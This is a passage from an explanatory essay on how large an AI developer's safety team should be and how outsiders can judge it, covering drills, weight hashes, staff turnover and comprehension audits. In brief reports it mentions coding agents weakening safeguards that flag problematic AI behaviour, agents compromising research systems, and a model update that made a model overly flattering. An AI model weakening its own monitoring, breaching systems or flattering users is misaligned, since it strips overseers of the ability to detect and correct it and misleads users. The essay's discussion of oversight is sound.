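A person should also approve every change an agent makes to tests, filters or monitoring. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A small team that lets agents maintain its safety software without review could lose a safeguard and not find out until an incident occurs.

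AI does little to reduce the minimum number of people needed for coverage. An agent can watch the logs overnight, wake the person on call and draft the incident report, which reduces the need for a staffed desk. But the developer still needs one person to approve the release and a second to cover when the first is away.

### Signs that a team is large enough

Many of the formula's inputs are guesses, so anyone judging a safety team should also look at what it has done. A regulator, customer or board member can ask for most of this evidence without knowing the team's size.

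One check is whether the developer released the version of the model that it tested. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai, Anthropic and Meta said they had. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor fine-tuning changes after testing and had not mentioned them in the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such changes are probably harmless, but a developer can't be sure without repeating some of the tests.

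An open-weight developer can prove with little effort that the model it released is the one that was tested, by including a hash of the weights in the test report. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file does, so anyone who downloads the weights can check that they match. For a hosted model, an auditor would need access to the company's servers to check this. The developer's filters and instructions to the model should also match the tested ones, since changing them can change how the model behaves.

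The team should also have run an emergency drill and recorded what went wrong. Useful records include how long it took someone to answer, to withdraw the model and to draft the report to the regulator. A drill held on a weekday morning, with everyone warned in advance, shows little about how the team would respond on a Sunday night. A real emergency is better evidence than a drill. For example, OpenAI told the Institute that it had used its rollback system when an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. An open-weight developer's drill should practise warning users and telling the authorities.

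Another good sign is that safety findings have delayed a release or changed a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July after agents compromised its research systems. A pause like that is expensive, so it suggests somebody had the power to order it.

A lack of delays is harder to interpret. Suppose one release in five has a problem that deserves a delay. A careful developer would still have a 64% chance of no delays in two releases, so a short record means little. Over ten releases the chance falls to 11%, and a customer should ask why there were none. Smaller changes made because of a test result, such as adding a filter or removing training data, are also evidence that testing affects releases.

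The team should also be able to continue its work after a resignation. If each person has a 15% chance of leaving each year, a team of four has a 48% chance of losing at least one. If each replacement takes six months to hire, the team will be short by an average of 0.3 of a person, and the formula doesn't include this shortfall. xAI lost several senior safety staff within weeks, and a team of two or three has little protection against that. A simple test is to have the deputy run the whole evaluation while the lead evaluator is on holiday and can't answer questions.

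*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check for laboratories where AI does much of the work. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development that depends on that work stops until they can. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might help by itself.

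Nobody seems to have tried these audits at a small developer, but a simple version would take an hour. Someone from another team could ask the evaluator why the test was suitable, how the scoring worked and what result would have stopped the release. If nobody can answer without asking the agent that wrote the test, the team has approved work it doesn't understand.

### Do authority and skill matter more than numbers?

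Any staffing formula is open to the objection that headcount does not measure authority or experience. Two people who can stop a launch will prevent more harm than five whom managers ignore, and one experienced evaluator may find more than three beginners. The Code sets no headcount, and METR (2025), in its example framework, asks for qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

The evidence on authority is fairly strong. Before the scandal at xAI, X's safety staff warned managers about the image tools, but the company launched the tools anyway. Large teams can lack authority too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have far more safety staff than any developer in this group, yet the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

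But those two companies also got C+ for risk assessment, while the five trailing companies got D- or F. The Institute attributed OpenAI's lead in this area to its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, both of which require staff. A larger team may not be able to stop a release, but it can find and document problems.

Authority is also of little use without time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists four ways human oversight can fail: the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the power to stop it. Only the last is purely a matter of authority, and more staff or better tools could help with the other three. The reviewers that He and colleagues studied could presumably have rejected a change, but as their workload doubled, they increasingly approved changes without comment.

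The formula already accounts for skill in part, because skill changes V. If inexperienced evaluators take twice as long, the institute's release work rises from 15 person-months to 30, and it needs 5.6 people instead of 4.1. The formula doesn't measure whether they would find the same problems. In biology they might not, however long they had, so the institute would do better to pay an expert for two weeks than to hire another generalist.

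No study seems to have compared safety teams of different sizes with the same authority and skill, so nobody can say how much size, authority and skill each contribute. But giving the head of safety the power to hold a release adds nothing to the payroll, so a developer with three safety staff should do that before hiring a fourth. If the three then approve results they haven't had time to read, the developer needs to hire the fourth.
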